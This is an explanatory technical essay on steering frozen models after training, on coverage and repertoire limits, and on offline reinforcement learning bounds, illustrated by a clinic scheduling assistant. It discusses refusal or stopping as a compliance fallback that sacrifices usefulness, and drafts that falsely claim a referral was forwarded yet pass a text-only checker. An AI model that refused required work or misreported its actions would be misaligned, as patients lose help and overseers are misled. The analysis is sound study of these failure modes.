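# Limits of Steering a Trained Model to Meet New Safety Requirements

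## What it means to steer a model after training

Steering a trained model means changing its behavior at run time without changing its weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training. The operator of a chatbot might filter its answers, generate several and keep the best one, add instructions to the text it receives, or alter its internal computations as it runs. Operators can also steer control policies, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. The model being steered is called frozen because its weights no longer change. Researchers also call it the base policy and write it as π_ref.

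Steering matters for safety because rules tend to change after training. An operator discovers a hazard or a regulator issues a requirement, and a model that met the old rules must meet new ones. How well steering can make the model comply depends on what the frozen model already does, at least occasionally. A filter can only remove outputs, so it helps little when a new rule requires something the model almost never produces.

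### Why the model stays fixed

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who revise a policy's objective but cannot modify the policy. Retraining may cost too much, any change may require governance review or a new validation, or the operators may have only limited access to data. A hospital that has deleted the patient records used to train a model cannot train on them again, whatever its budget.

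Meeting new requirements by retraining takes more resources as a model is used in more places. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the examples of a delivery company that wants its robots to keep off residential lawns and a household that does not want a robot arm to carry a dripping bowl over the stove. Neither preference means that the policy is defective. Training a new version for every customer would take more data and computation each time and would undermine the benefit of having one broadly reusable policy. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) similarly argues that retraining language models for each new kind of failure is often impractical.

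The argument from approval is less clear-cut, because a frozen policy with a new filter on its output is arguably a new system too, and whoever approved the original may want to examine the combination. Hossain and colleagues respond by keeping the steered policy close to the validated one. That may reduce the scope of the review, but it does not clearly remove the need for one.

### A model as a distribution, and a clinic

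For each input x, a generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs, where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model produces output y. Running the model draws one output at random from this distribution, so the same question can get different replies.

Suppose a clinic uses a frozen language model to schedule appointments. Months after installing it, the clinic's doctors decide that whenever a patient's message mentions certain symptoms, such as chest pain, the assistant must pass the message to a nurse and confirm receipt. We call what the model must do to satisfy the new safety rule the required behavior. The assistant learned from booking conversations, so if a patient writes that her chest has hurt since morning and asks about Thursday, it will usually offer her a Thursday slot. Let p be the share of the assistant's sampled responses to such messages that do both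 things the rule demands. A response that advises her to call the clinic does not count toward p, nor does one that forwards the message without confirming receipt.

### How the main methods act

Rejection sampling and best-of-N choose among finished outputs. Both need a checker, which can be a reward model (a network trained to score quality), a classifier, a verifier or a hand-written rule. In rejection sampling, the clinic would draw responses until the checker accepts one. In best-of-N, it would draw N responses and send the one with the highest score. Robots can also choose among candidate actions. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) consider a robot arm that has learned several ways to pick up a mug, including by the handle and with its gripper inside the cup, which is unsuitable when serving a guest water. Their system predicts the outcome of each motion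 the robot's policy proposes, and a model that handles both images and language picks the most suitable one. They state that the method assumes the policy can already produce the right behavior but fails to select it reliably.

Guided decoding applies the checker while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the checker's scores influence which token or stretch of text comes next. Lin and Zhang also use the reward model's gradient, which indicates how small changes to the text would alter its score, to insert a few tokens where the model is uncertain how to continue.

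Developers can also steer a frozen model by combining its outputs with those of other models. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) pairs a frozen specialist, such as a medical model, with a small safety-tuned model. It blends the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens, after which the specialist continues alone. Proxy-tuning, as described in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), instead takes the difference between a small model's scores before and after tuning and adds it to the frozen model's scores. According to *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025), a transfer of this kind reached up to 73 percent of the helpfulness that came from fine-tuning the large model itself.

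Activation steering adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength, to a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A common way to get the vector is to average the hidden states over texts that show the wanted trait and subtract the average over texts that lack it. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this usually takes less data than fine-tuning. The strength is hard to set. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried 150 traits on three small language models. Across the whole range of strengths, only about 11 to 23 percent of attempts, depending on the model and the method used to compute the vector, gave a coherent answer that showed the trait. Low strengths left the trait out, and high strengths made the text incoherent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues use "steering"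 only for this technique, which is narrower than the general sense.

Prompting changes the model's input. The clinic could add the new rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and p might rise sharply or hardly at all. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) groups prompting with guided decoding under "inference-time alignment", a common name for steering in language-model research. A safety prompt can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. When Chawla and colleagues gave one to Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without instruction training, it refused 14.3 percent of harmful requests, against 16.9 percent with no prompt. An assistant trained to follow instructions would probably have done better.

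Gradient guidance suits diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of movements. Between steps, the guidance uses a gradient to find a small change to the unfinished plan that would reduce an unwanted quantity, such as the distance travelled over grass, and shifts the plan in that direction. Jia and How illustrate one delivery in which this cut the distance over grass from 28.3 meters to zero. The gradient can also come from a trained classifier, as *PPGuide* (2026) explains, or from a model that predicts the results of the robot's movements, as in *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025). Guidance that is too strong makes the motion jerky or incoherent, because it pushes the plan too far from those the policy learned to refine.

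Rejection sampling and best-of-N leave the model's distribution unchanged, so p stays the same and the operator has to draw more samples. Prompting, mixing, activation steering and gradient guidance change the distribution being sampled, which can raise or lower p. Guided decoding also changes that distribution, often by choosing among continuations the model generates.

### Support, coverage and repertoire

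The support of a model is the set of outputs whose probability is above zero. For ordinary language models, the support nearly always includes responses that pass something to a nurse, even if the assistant has never produced one. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash?* that, unless something masks certain tokens, every finite text that the generation rules permit is possible, but many correct ones have so little probability that sampling effectively never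 finds them.

Many robot policies also leave every permitted action possible. For each component of a movement, such as the torque on a joint, the policy network outputs a mean and a spread, then draws the actual value from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around the mean. The curve never reaches zero, so even a range of values far from the mean has some probability. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) describes Gaussian policies as dominant in continuous control. It also notes that the distribution is unbounded while a machine has finite limits, a mismatch engineers handle by squashing the draws into the permitted range. A perfect evasive maneuver is therefore in the policy's support, even when it is too unlikely to ever occur in practice.

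Some outputs are impossible for a trained model to produce, mostly because of settings around the model. Common samplers keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k), or the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p), and give every other token a probability of zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often words chosen by human writers fell outside such cut-offs in five open models. About 18 percent of tokens did with k at 10, and about 8 percent with k at 50 or a top-p total of 0.9. The words a clinic needs may therefore be impossible under one setting but only unlikely under another, even with the same weights. Robots can be restricted in a similar way. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) points out that a Gaussian policy in deterministic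 mode returns only its mean, which excludes every other action until the operator turns the randomness back on. Operators can lift either restriction without retraining, but the outputs this restores usually have a small probability.

When a model does assign zero probability to an output, this limits some ways of mixing it with another model more than others. Hossain and colleagues combine a frozen policy with a second one by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power. If the list of actions is finite, any action with zero probability under the frozen policy then stays at zero, whatever its probability under the second. With a weighted average, as in ALIGNBEAM, a token with zero probability in one model can still receive some from the other.

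Nearly every response is in a model's support, so support is a poor guide to what an operator can get from the model. A more useful measure is coverage, which is how much probability the frozen model, or a dataset, gives to what a target policy does. Suppose the target is an ideal assistant that always refers patients with chest pain to a nurse. The clinic's assistant covers this target well if it does the same in a fair share of its responses, and badly if it does so once in a million, even though the referral is still in its support. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) expresses coverage through the average ratio between the target's probabilities and the model's. Research on learning from fixed logs also uses a stricter, worst-case ratio called the concentrability coefficient. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes the sampling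 budget into account. For a budget of N samples, it measures the share of the target's responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the target does. A smaller share means better coverage.

The repertoire of a frozen model is the set of behaviors it produces often enough for an operator to reach them within a stated number of samples, so its size depends on that number. A clinic that has time for only sixteen drafts while a patient waits has a smaller repertoire to work with than a laboratory that can draw thousands from the same model. Wu and colleagues measure this by counting a question as within reach if at least one of n answers, sampled under fixed decoding settings, passes verification. On a leg-counting puzzle, their starting model, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 4 percent of the questions in one attempt and 40 percent in 1,024 attempts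 with the same weights. The other 60 percent were outside the repertoire at 1,024 samples, but the model might solve some of them with more.

Offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn decisions from a fixed set of records, has a similar convention. According to *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers often define the support as only those actions whose probability exceeds a small threshold, since rarer actions hardly appear in the data. "Support" can therefore mean "possible" in one paper and "common enough to observe" in another. A behavior outside a model's repertoire is nearly always still in its support in the strict sense of "possible," but it is too rare to reach.

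### Requirements and prohibitions

Suppose the clinic also forbids the assistant from giving dosage advice. Nearly everything a scheduling assistant writes already complies, so the clinic can discard the occasional draft that doesn't and send another. If every draft breaks the ban, the assistant can still comply by refusing to answer. The rule about the nurse is harder to enforce this way because only a fraction p of drafts follow it, and if p is tiny, there may be none to send. Refusing doesn't help either, since it leaves the patient with chest pain without a nurse. Lin and Zhang make the same point about language models in general, that search alone cannot recover good responses if the model rarely produces them.

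The patient may also go without a nurse because the checker fails to recognize the right response, even if the assistant produces it reasonably often. If the assistant writes that a nurse has the message but has forwarded nothing, the draft will still look right to a checker that reads only the text. A draft that forwards the message correctly but in odd wording may score badly. Drawing more samples helps when right responses are rare, though it takes a lot of compute. With a faulty checker it can do harm, because a larger pool also holds more drafts that score well for the wrong reasons. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows for this reason.

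## Offline reinforcement learning theory: what fixed data can support

The clinic could use its log of past conversations to compute a better way of answering, instead of drawing more drafts from its assistant. Offline reinforcement learning deals with problems of this kind, in which the learner cannot try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials and online education among the uses, since testing unproven decisions there would put patients and students at risk. Theorists have worked out in some detail which behaviors a fixed log can support, and later work on frozen models uses the same notion of coverage.

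### States, actions and occupancy

A state s is the situation the system faces, such as the conversation so far, and an action a is what the system does next. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. After acting, the system receives a reward r(s, a), here between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value J(π) of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

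The theory relies on a second description of a policy, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This is its occupancy measure:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a, following π)

The factor 1 − γ makes all the occupancies add up to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the policy always takes an action at the first step but never afterward, that action has an occupancy of 0.1. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and summing gives (1 − γ)J(π), so the occupancies and rewards determine a policy's value.

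Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a record in the log shows action a in state s. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient of a policy as the smallest number C^π for which

d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every state and action.

If π produced the log, the ratio is 1 everywhere. Suppose instead that each chest-pain message is a separate one-step decision and the target policy always refers the patient to a nurse. If 1 percent of the records show a referral, the coefficient is 100. If referrals have no chance of appearing in the log, it is infinite.

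### An action missing from the log

Suppose the log holds a thousand chest-pain messages, and the assistant answered every one by offering a slot, which earned an average reward of 0.5. The log contains no referrals. In one world a referral earns 1, and in another it earns 0. Both worlds produce the same log, so any algorithm that uses only the log must choose the referral with the same probability q in both. Its expected loss, compared with the better action, is (1 − q)/2 in the first world and q/2 in the second. These losses add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more, no matter how many more offered slots are added to the log.

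The clinic may know which action is right, because its doctors wrote the rule, but still not know what will happen after that action. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) studies the case where the learner knows the rewards and costs but not how the world responds to an action. The argument from two worlds then applies to the response. A forwarded message may reach a nurse who calls back within minutes, or it may land in an inbox that nobody reads, and a log without referrals is equally consistent with both.

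An algorithm can get around this only by assuming a link between recorded and unrecorded actions. For example, Jiang and Xie show that if the value of an action is a weighted sum of known features, the log may be enough even when the concentrability coefficient is infinite, provided that the recorded actions vary along every feature that matters. Referrals for other symptoms might support a conclusion about chest pain in this way, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as the assumed link, which may be impossible to test from the log.

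### Covering every policy or only one

The simplest way to use a log is to estimate the value of every candidate policy and choose the one with the highest estimate. This works if the log covers all the candidates, meaning that none of them has a large coefficient. That condition is hard to meet. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped task, where each sequence of choices leads to a different place. With two actions at each of twenty steps, there are over a million paths, and some policy has a coefficient at least as large as the number of paths, whatever the log contains.

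A much weaker condition is that the log covers one comparator policy, meaning the policy the result is measured against. It could be the best policy or just a decent one that complies with the rules. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a small example to show that choosing the action with the highest estimated reward does not work under this condition. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If one of these poor actions appears in the log only once and happens to give 1, its estimated reward is 1 and the method picks it. They prove that for any log of 500 or more records, there is a problem in which this mistake lowers the reward by nearly 0.3 on average, even though over 90 percent of the records show the best action.

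Pessimism corrects this by discounting the estimates that rest on few records. For each of k actions, the method counts the records N(a) that contain it and computes a penalty

b(a) = √( log(2k/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where δ is the risk of error that the user accepts. It then chooses the action with the highest average reward minus penalty. With two actions and δ at 0.05, an action that paid 1 on its only appearance scores 1 − 1.48 = −0.48. An action that averaged 0.5 over 400 records scores 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43 and wins. An action absent from the log gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

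The proof that this needs only one covered action is short. Write R(a) for an action's true reward and L(a) for its discounted score, a* for the comparator and â for the action the method picks. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, no score exceeds the true reward, so R(â) ≥ L(â). The method picked the highest score, so L(â) ≥ L(a*). Therefore

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

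The right-hand side is how much the method underestimates the comparator. It is at most twice the comparator's penalty, or about 0.15 with 400 records. Errors about the other actions no longer appear in the bound, because a rarely recorded action can no longer be chosen just because its estimate is too high by chance.

In tasks with many steps, the algorithm subtracts a penalty each time it updates its estimate of the value of a state and action. A state with few or no records therefore gets a low value, and so do the earlier actions that lead to it. The final loss depends only on the penalties along the comparator's path, so the log can be empty elsewhere.

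### How much coverage is enough

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the pessimistic method's loss and a lower bound on the loss of any method. Let C be the coefficient of the best policy, N the number of records and S the number of states. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the losses are as follows.

| Problem | Loss the pessimistic method guarantees | Loss no method can beat on every problem |
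|---|---|---|
| One state, C at least 2 | √(C/N) | √(C/N) |
| Two or more states, one decision each | √(S(C−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C−1)/N) + S/N |
| Sequences of decisions | √(SC / ((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C−1) / ((1−γ)³N)) + S / ((1−γ)²N) |

In the first row, if the best action makes up 1/C of the log, then N/C is roughly the number of records that show it, and √(C/N) is the usual sampling error of an average over that many records. For an action that appears once in 10,000 records, getting the loss down to about 0.1 takes on the order of a million records, about a hundred of which show the action. When N is well below C, the log probably contains no example of the best action, and the lower bound stays at a constant.

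The S/N terms come from states where the log lacks the best action by chance. With a single state, the probability of this falls exponentially as the log grows. With two or more, the probability that the best action is missing in at least one of them can fall as slowly as 1/N. A clinic whose rule covers forty symptoms should therefore expect its log to lack the best action for at least one of them, even if the log looks rich overall.

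The lower bounds show that coverage is necessary in the worst case. For every method, there is some problem with coefficient C or less on which the method loses at least the stated amount. A given log with poor coverage may still be harmless, for instance if all the actions are equally good, but the coefficient alone can't guarantee a good result for any method. For sequences of decisions, the upper and lower bounds also depend differently on γ, so this analysis doesn't settle exactly how much poor coverage increases the loss in long tasks.

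Coverage is also not always sufficient. These bounds grow with the number of states, and when states are images or conversations, that number is so large that a learner has to generalize from one state to another. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) collects results on when this works. In one result, the log covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner's family of functions contains the true value of every policy, yet learning can still require a number of records that grows with the cube root of the number of states. This happens because of records of situations that cannot arise in use, such as a cleaning robot placed on a shelf. Further assumptions about the log or the functions rule this out. For a clinic, a small coefficient therefore removes one obstacle to learning a compliant policy but leaves others.

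### Staying inside the data

Pessimism steers the learner toward behavior already in the log. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this tendency can outweigh the reward. They trained policies for a simulated hopping robot after replacing the true rewards in the log with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did better than both the policy that had collected the data and direct imitation of that policy. They also kept the robot from falling for longer, although the altered rewards did not favor staying upright.

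Li and colleagues' explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect maximizes whatever reward the log contains, under the constraint that it stays within the recorded states and actions. Staying within them works well for many logs because people who collect data on robots or patients usually stop a run when it goes wrong, so the long stretches of recorded behavior are mostly successful. They conclude that offline learning is safe without an explicit safety constraint as long as the data contain only safe states.

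That condition is doubtful whenever a rule has just changed, because a log from before the change shows what used to be acceptable. Pessimism protects against unknown consequences but not against familiar behavior that has become unacceptable. If every recorded delivery crossed a lawn, a strongly pessimistic robot will tend to keep crossing lawns after its owner forbids it, because the log contains no other route. Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a log can conflict with the user's intention, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behavior.

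### Adding limits on cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs c_i(s, a) to the model, each with a limit τ_i that its expected total must not exceed. Written in terms of occupancies, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimization in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximize Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a), for every state s′
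- Σ d(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) τ_i, for every cost i
- d(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and each cost limit is multiplied by 1 − γ because the occupancies are. The first constraint requires the time a policy spends in each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the flow into it, which ensures that some policy has these occupancies. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total for its state recovers that policy. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses an equivalent version in which safety signals must stay above thresholds.

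A learner with a fixed log can trust its estimates only for occupancies that the log covers. One way to enforce this is to add the constraint d(s, a) ≤ Bμ(s, a), where B is the largest concentrability coefficient the learner will accept. The extra constraint can make a solvable problem unsolvable. In the clinic's one-step decision, where γ is 0, suppose an offered slot has a cost of 1 and a referral has a cost of 0. A cost limit of 0.1 then requires at least 90 percent of chest-pain messages to lead to a referral. Without the extra constraint, a policy that always refers meets this limit. But if 1 percent of the log shows referrals and B is 20, referrals can have an occupancy of at most 0.2. Slots then have an occupancy of at least 0.8, so the cost is at least eight times the limit. No policy satisfies all the constraints unless B is at least 90. If the log contains no referrals, no value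 of B is large enough.

In longer tasks, the flow constraint can exclude an action that the log covers well. The clinic's rule requires forwarding the message and confirming receipt. Suppose the old system forwarded many messages, but each of those records ends at the moment of forwarding. The state "message forwarded" then has no recorded action, so its occupancy must be zero. Because forwarding leads to that state, the flow constraint requires the occupancy of forwarding to be zero as well.

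Theorems in this area generally assume that such cases do not arise. Hong and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. They call it mild because one can loosen the limits slightly, but in the clinic's example with B at 20, the limit would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Slater's condition also does not require the compliant policy to appear in the log. Ko and colleagues separately assume that the log covers an optimal policy among those that satisfy the constraints. This second assumption fails when a new rule demands behavior the old system hardly ever showed.

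### Why adjusting penalties strains the data

Many algorithms for constrained problems turn each limit into a penalty of adjustable size. With one cost, they work with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) + λ(τ − J_C(π)),

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost, and λ the price of each unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to increase L at the current price, then raises λ if the new policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy has room to spare. Over many rounds, the price should settle at a level where the policy just complies.

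The second update requires an estimate of J_C for whatever policy the first one has produced. Before reaching a good policy, the algorithm may produce policies that behave in ways the log rarely records, and its estimates of J_C for these can be badly wrong. If an estimate is too low, the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise. Deliberately cautious estimates do not obviously solve this, since a compliant policy with few records behind it would then appear to violate the constraint and raise the multiplier unnecessarily. Hong and colleagues assume that the log covers every candidate policy, which avoids the problem but gives up the advantage of pessimism.

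Ko and colleagues avoid the intermediate evaluations by searching over occupancies. Their method gives each recorded state-action pair a weight w(s, a), representing the ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a), and caps the weights at a fixed bound. It then estimates the reward, the costs and any violation of the flow constraint from weighted averages over the records. Because the search is limited to occupancies that the log covers, it doesn't require estimating what an arbitrary policy would do outside the log.

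The obvious formula for turning the weights back into a policy requires μ, which the learner usually doesn't know. Earlier methods got around this by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. Ko and colleagues prove that, with a finite log, this imitation can produce a poor policy even when the weights are correct. They therefore keep two copies of the occupancy in the program, one for the weighted averages and one that contains the policy as an explicit variable, and require the copies to agree.

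The resulting policy earns nearly as much as the best compliant policy and exceeds each limit by at most a small margin, which shrinks in proportion to C/√n for n records and a concentrability bound C. This guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the learner's functions can represent certain value functions of every candidate policy. The earlier *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) also requires only partial coverage, but it assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. An operator who needs a limit to hold exactly can aim for a slightly stricter one, as Hong and colleagues do with their own method. None of this helps if the log covers no compliant policy.

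### Refusing or stopping as a fallback

A system can comply with most prohibitions, such as the clinic's ban on dosage advice, by refusing, sending nothing or stopping, and no records are needed to establish that these options comply. But complying this way can make the system much less useful. In simulated tests by Ko and colleagues, their method stayed within the cost limit on all eight tasks, but on one, involving a four-legged runner, it incurred no cost and scored only 0.03 on a scale where recorded runs span roughly 0 to 1.

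When a requirement calls for action, as the clinic's rule about the nurse does, refusing adds no compliant policy to the program. A hand-written rule that forwards every chest-pain message would add one, but that rule would then perform the required behavior instead of the model.

Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous. A robot arm that halts while holding a dripping bowl over a stove leaves the bowl where its owner did not want it, and a car that stops in a tunnel creates a new hazard. The consequences of stopping, like those of any other action, depend on the state, so if the log contains no stops at that point in the task, the learner has no better basis for evaluating a stop than for evaluating a referral.

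The system has to plan from the beginning to keep a safe stop available. Li and colleagues explain that choosing a recorded action at every step is not enough, because logs often end where someone intervened, and recorded actions can lead straight to that point. In their grid-world example, a policy that imitated the log failed, while a pessimistic planner reached the goal because it accounted for where each action would eventually lead. An operator could build this into the linear program by limiting visits to states from which stopping is unsafe. This limit would rule out some otherwise acceptable policies, so even a prohibition could become impossible to meet with the occupancies that the log covers.

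### From a dataset to a frozen model

The concentrability coefficient can be applied to a frozen model as well as to a log. Replacing μ with π_ref(y | x) makes the coefficient the largest ratio of a target's probabilities to the model's. If the target is the clinic's own assistant restricted to compliant responses, this ratio is 1/p, where p is the share of the assistant's responses that are compliant. A large ratio means that the log, or the model's output, contains little of what the target does.

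Missing data and rare behavior in a frozen model cause different problems. When a log lacks referrals, the clinic can still make one, since anyone can forward a message to a nurse, but it cannot use the log to evaluate how well that would turn out. With a frozen model, the problem can be the reverse. The clinic's staff may recognize a correct referral at once, and may even have written a perfect example, but sampling from the model almost never produces one.

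In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a learner that starts from a base model and tries to find responses with high reward. They count separately how many responses the learner draws from the model and how many times it asks for a response to be scored. A learner that explores deliberately can succeed with a moderate number of scores even when the base model covers the target badly. In the worst case, however, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of responses at least proportional to the largest ratio of the target's probabilities to the base model's, up to a ceiling that depends on how far the target may depart from the base model.

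This bound holds even if the learner may also sample from adjusted versions of the model, which an operator limited to drawing from π_ref cannot do. Foster and colleagues prove it for a simple family of models, in which an adjustment multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of a linear score. That family includes language models in which only the last layer changes. The proof does not settle whether the same bound applies when every layer changes. For an operator who only draws responses and selects among them, the basic difficulty is clear without a theorem, because if one response in a million complies, it takes a million draws on average to see one.

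A frozen model also has two advantages over a log. An operator can keep sampling the model while the budget lasts, so a behavior missing from the first thousand samples may appear later, whereas a log never grows. An operator with access to the model's probabilities can also write a compliant response and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, while a learner with a log usually has to treat μ as unknown.

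Filling a gap in a log requires trying the missing action or getting knowledge about its effects from elsewhere. When a model rarely produces a behavior, the options are to draw more samples, change the distribution or use a source outside the model. Pessimism addresses evaluation errors, and a run-time version can limit the damage from an unreliable checker. But pessimism favors what the model already does, so it cannot make a rare behavior more common.

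Both shortages can occur in the same system because many checkers are also trained on fixed data. If the clinic trains a reward model on ratings of its assistant's past responses, and one response in ten thousand contained a proper referral, the ratings will cover very few proper referrals. The assistant will seldom write one, and when it does, the reward model will have little basis for giving it a high score.

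## Theory of choosing among a model's own responses

Best-of-N and rejection sampling work only if the model produces a good response by chance and the checker identifies it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) includes the first condition in its definition of the task, which starts from a model "capable of generating high-reward responses by chance." With a few assumptions about the clinic's assistant, we can calculate how much each condition limits these methods.

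### Sampling with a perfect checker

Suppose the checker never makes a mistake and the clinic draws its drafts independently. A single draft fails to comply with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of N drafts complies is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each draft independently has a small probability p of meeting the requirement, N has to be about 3/p for a 95 percent chance that at least one of N drafts meets it. That is 299 drafts when p is 0.01 and about 3 million when p is one in a million. A clinic with time for only sixteen drafts succeeds about 15 percent of the time when p is 0.01, and it needs a p of about 0.17 to reach 95 percent.

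The formula applies to one message at a time, and p can vary a lot between messages. Suppose the assistant makes a proper referral in 2 percent of drafts when a patient writes "chest pain" and almost never when she writes "tightness." If the two wordings are equally common, p averages 0.01, but drawing 299 drafts for every message helps only the patients who wrote "chest pain."

### A ceiling for every way of choosing

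The coverage coefficient of a target policy π is the average, over the target's own responses, of the ratio between its probabilities and the model's:

C = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y).

For the assistant restricted to its compliant responses, every ratio is 1/p, so the average is also 1/p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other policy that always complies has a smaller coefficient, but some have a far larger one. If the doctors insist on one exact wording that the model writes once in a billion drafts, the coefficient is a billion, even if one draft in a hundred makes a proper referral in other words. Sampling is therefore much better suited to rules that require a certain effect than to those that require exact wording.

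Now consider any policy that gives no response more than C times its probability under the frozen model. Adding up the probabilities of the compliant responses gives

Σ π(y) ≤ C · Σ π_ref(y) = C · p,

so this policy complies at most C times p of the time. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely, as Sriraman and Block note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). The same holds for any rule that returns one of N drafts, because a response has to turn up among the drafts before any rule can pick it. With sixteen drafts and p at 0.0001, even the best possible checker cannot get the assistant to comply more than 0.16 percent of the time. Sriraman and Block also prove that there are targets with probabilities at most M times the model's for which every sampling method needs roughly M draws, even with a perfect checker.

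### When the checker accepts bad responses

Suppose the checker accepts every good response but also 1 percent of bad ones, and the clinic sends the first draft it accepts. If f is the rate at which it accepts bad responses, the share of accepted responses that are good is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

When p is 0.01, 1 percent of drafts are good and 0.99 percent are bad but wrongly accepted, so about half of the accepted responses are bad. When p is 0.0001, about 99 percent of accepted responses are bad. Sampling more drafts doesn't reduce this share, because the number of drafts does not appear in the formula.

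The clinic might not notice, because when p is 0.0001 the checker accepts a draft after about a hundred tries on average, while a proper referral takes ten thousand. For 95 percent of accepted responses to be good, the checker could accept only about one in 1,900 bad responses when p is 0.01, and one in 190,000 when p is 0.0001. Confirming the second rate with 95 percent confidence would require testing the checker on some 570,000 bad responses and seeing it reject them all. Rejecting good responses also raises the share of accepted responses that are bad. If the checker rejects half of the proper referrals, about two thirds of what it accepts is bad when p is 0.01.

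Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, apply this reasoning to computer programs, with unit tests as the checker. Resampling cannot lower the probability that a wrong program passes, so it cannot raise accuracy beyond a certain level, however many samples are drawn. On two sets of programming problems whose tests check only a limited range of cases, weaker models had higher false-positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between accuracy and false positives on three other problem sets. If the same is true of safety rules, f may rise as p falls, and the calculation above is too optimistic because it holds f fixed.

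Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they penalized false positives. Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose p is 0.2 for half of the messages and zero for the rest, with f at 1 percent. After fifty drafts, the checker has accepted a response to nearly all of the easy messages, so the clinic is drafting almost only for the hard ones, where any accepted response is bad. If the clinic stopped earlier and passed the remaining patients to a receptionist, it would lose few good responses and avoid many bad ones.

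### Checkers that give scores

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. For a fixed message, let r\*(y) be the true reward of a response and r̂(y) the checker's score, both between 0 and a maximum R. Huang and colleagues measure the checker's error as the average squared difference over responses drawn from the frozen model:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r\*(y))², with y drawn from π_ref.

The error is averaged over the model's usual responses, so mistakes about rare ones barely change it. If proper referrals make up 0.01 percent of drafts and the checker scores every draft as worthless, its average squared error is only 0.0001, even though it has missed every response the clinic wants.

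The loss of a method is the comparator policy's average true reward minus the method's own. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every method and every C from 16 up to the largest coefficient any policy has, there is a true reward, a checker with error ε² and a comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most C for which the loss is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

The bound is informative only when it is below the maximum reward. No amount of computation can remove it, because computation does not supply the missing information about which responses are good.

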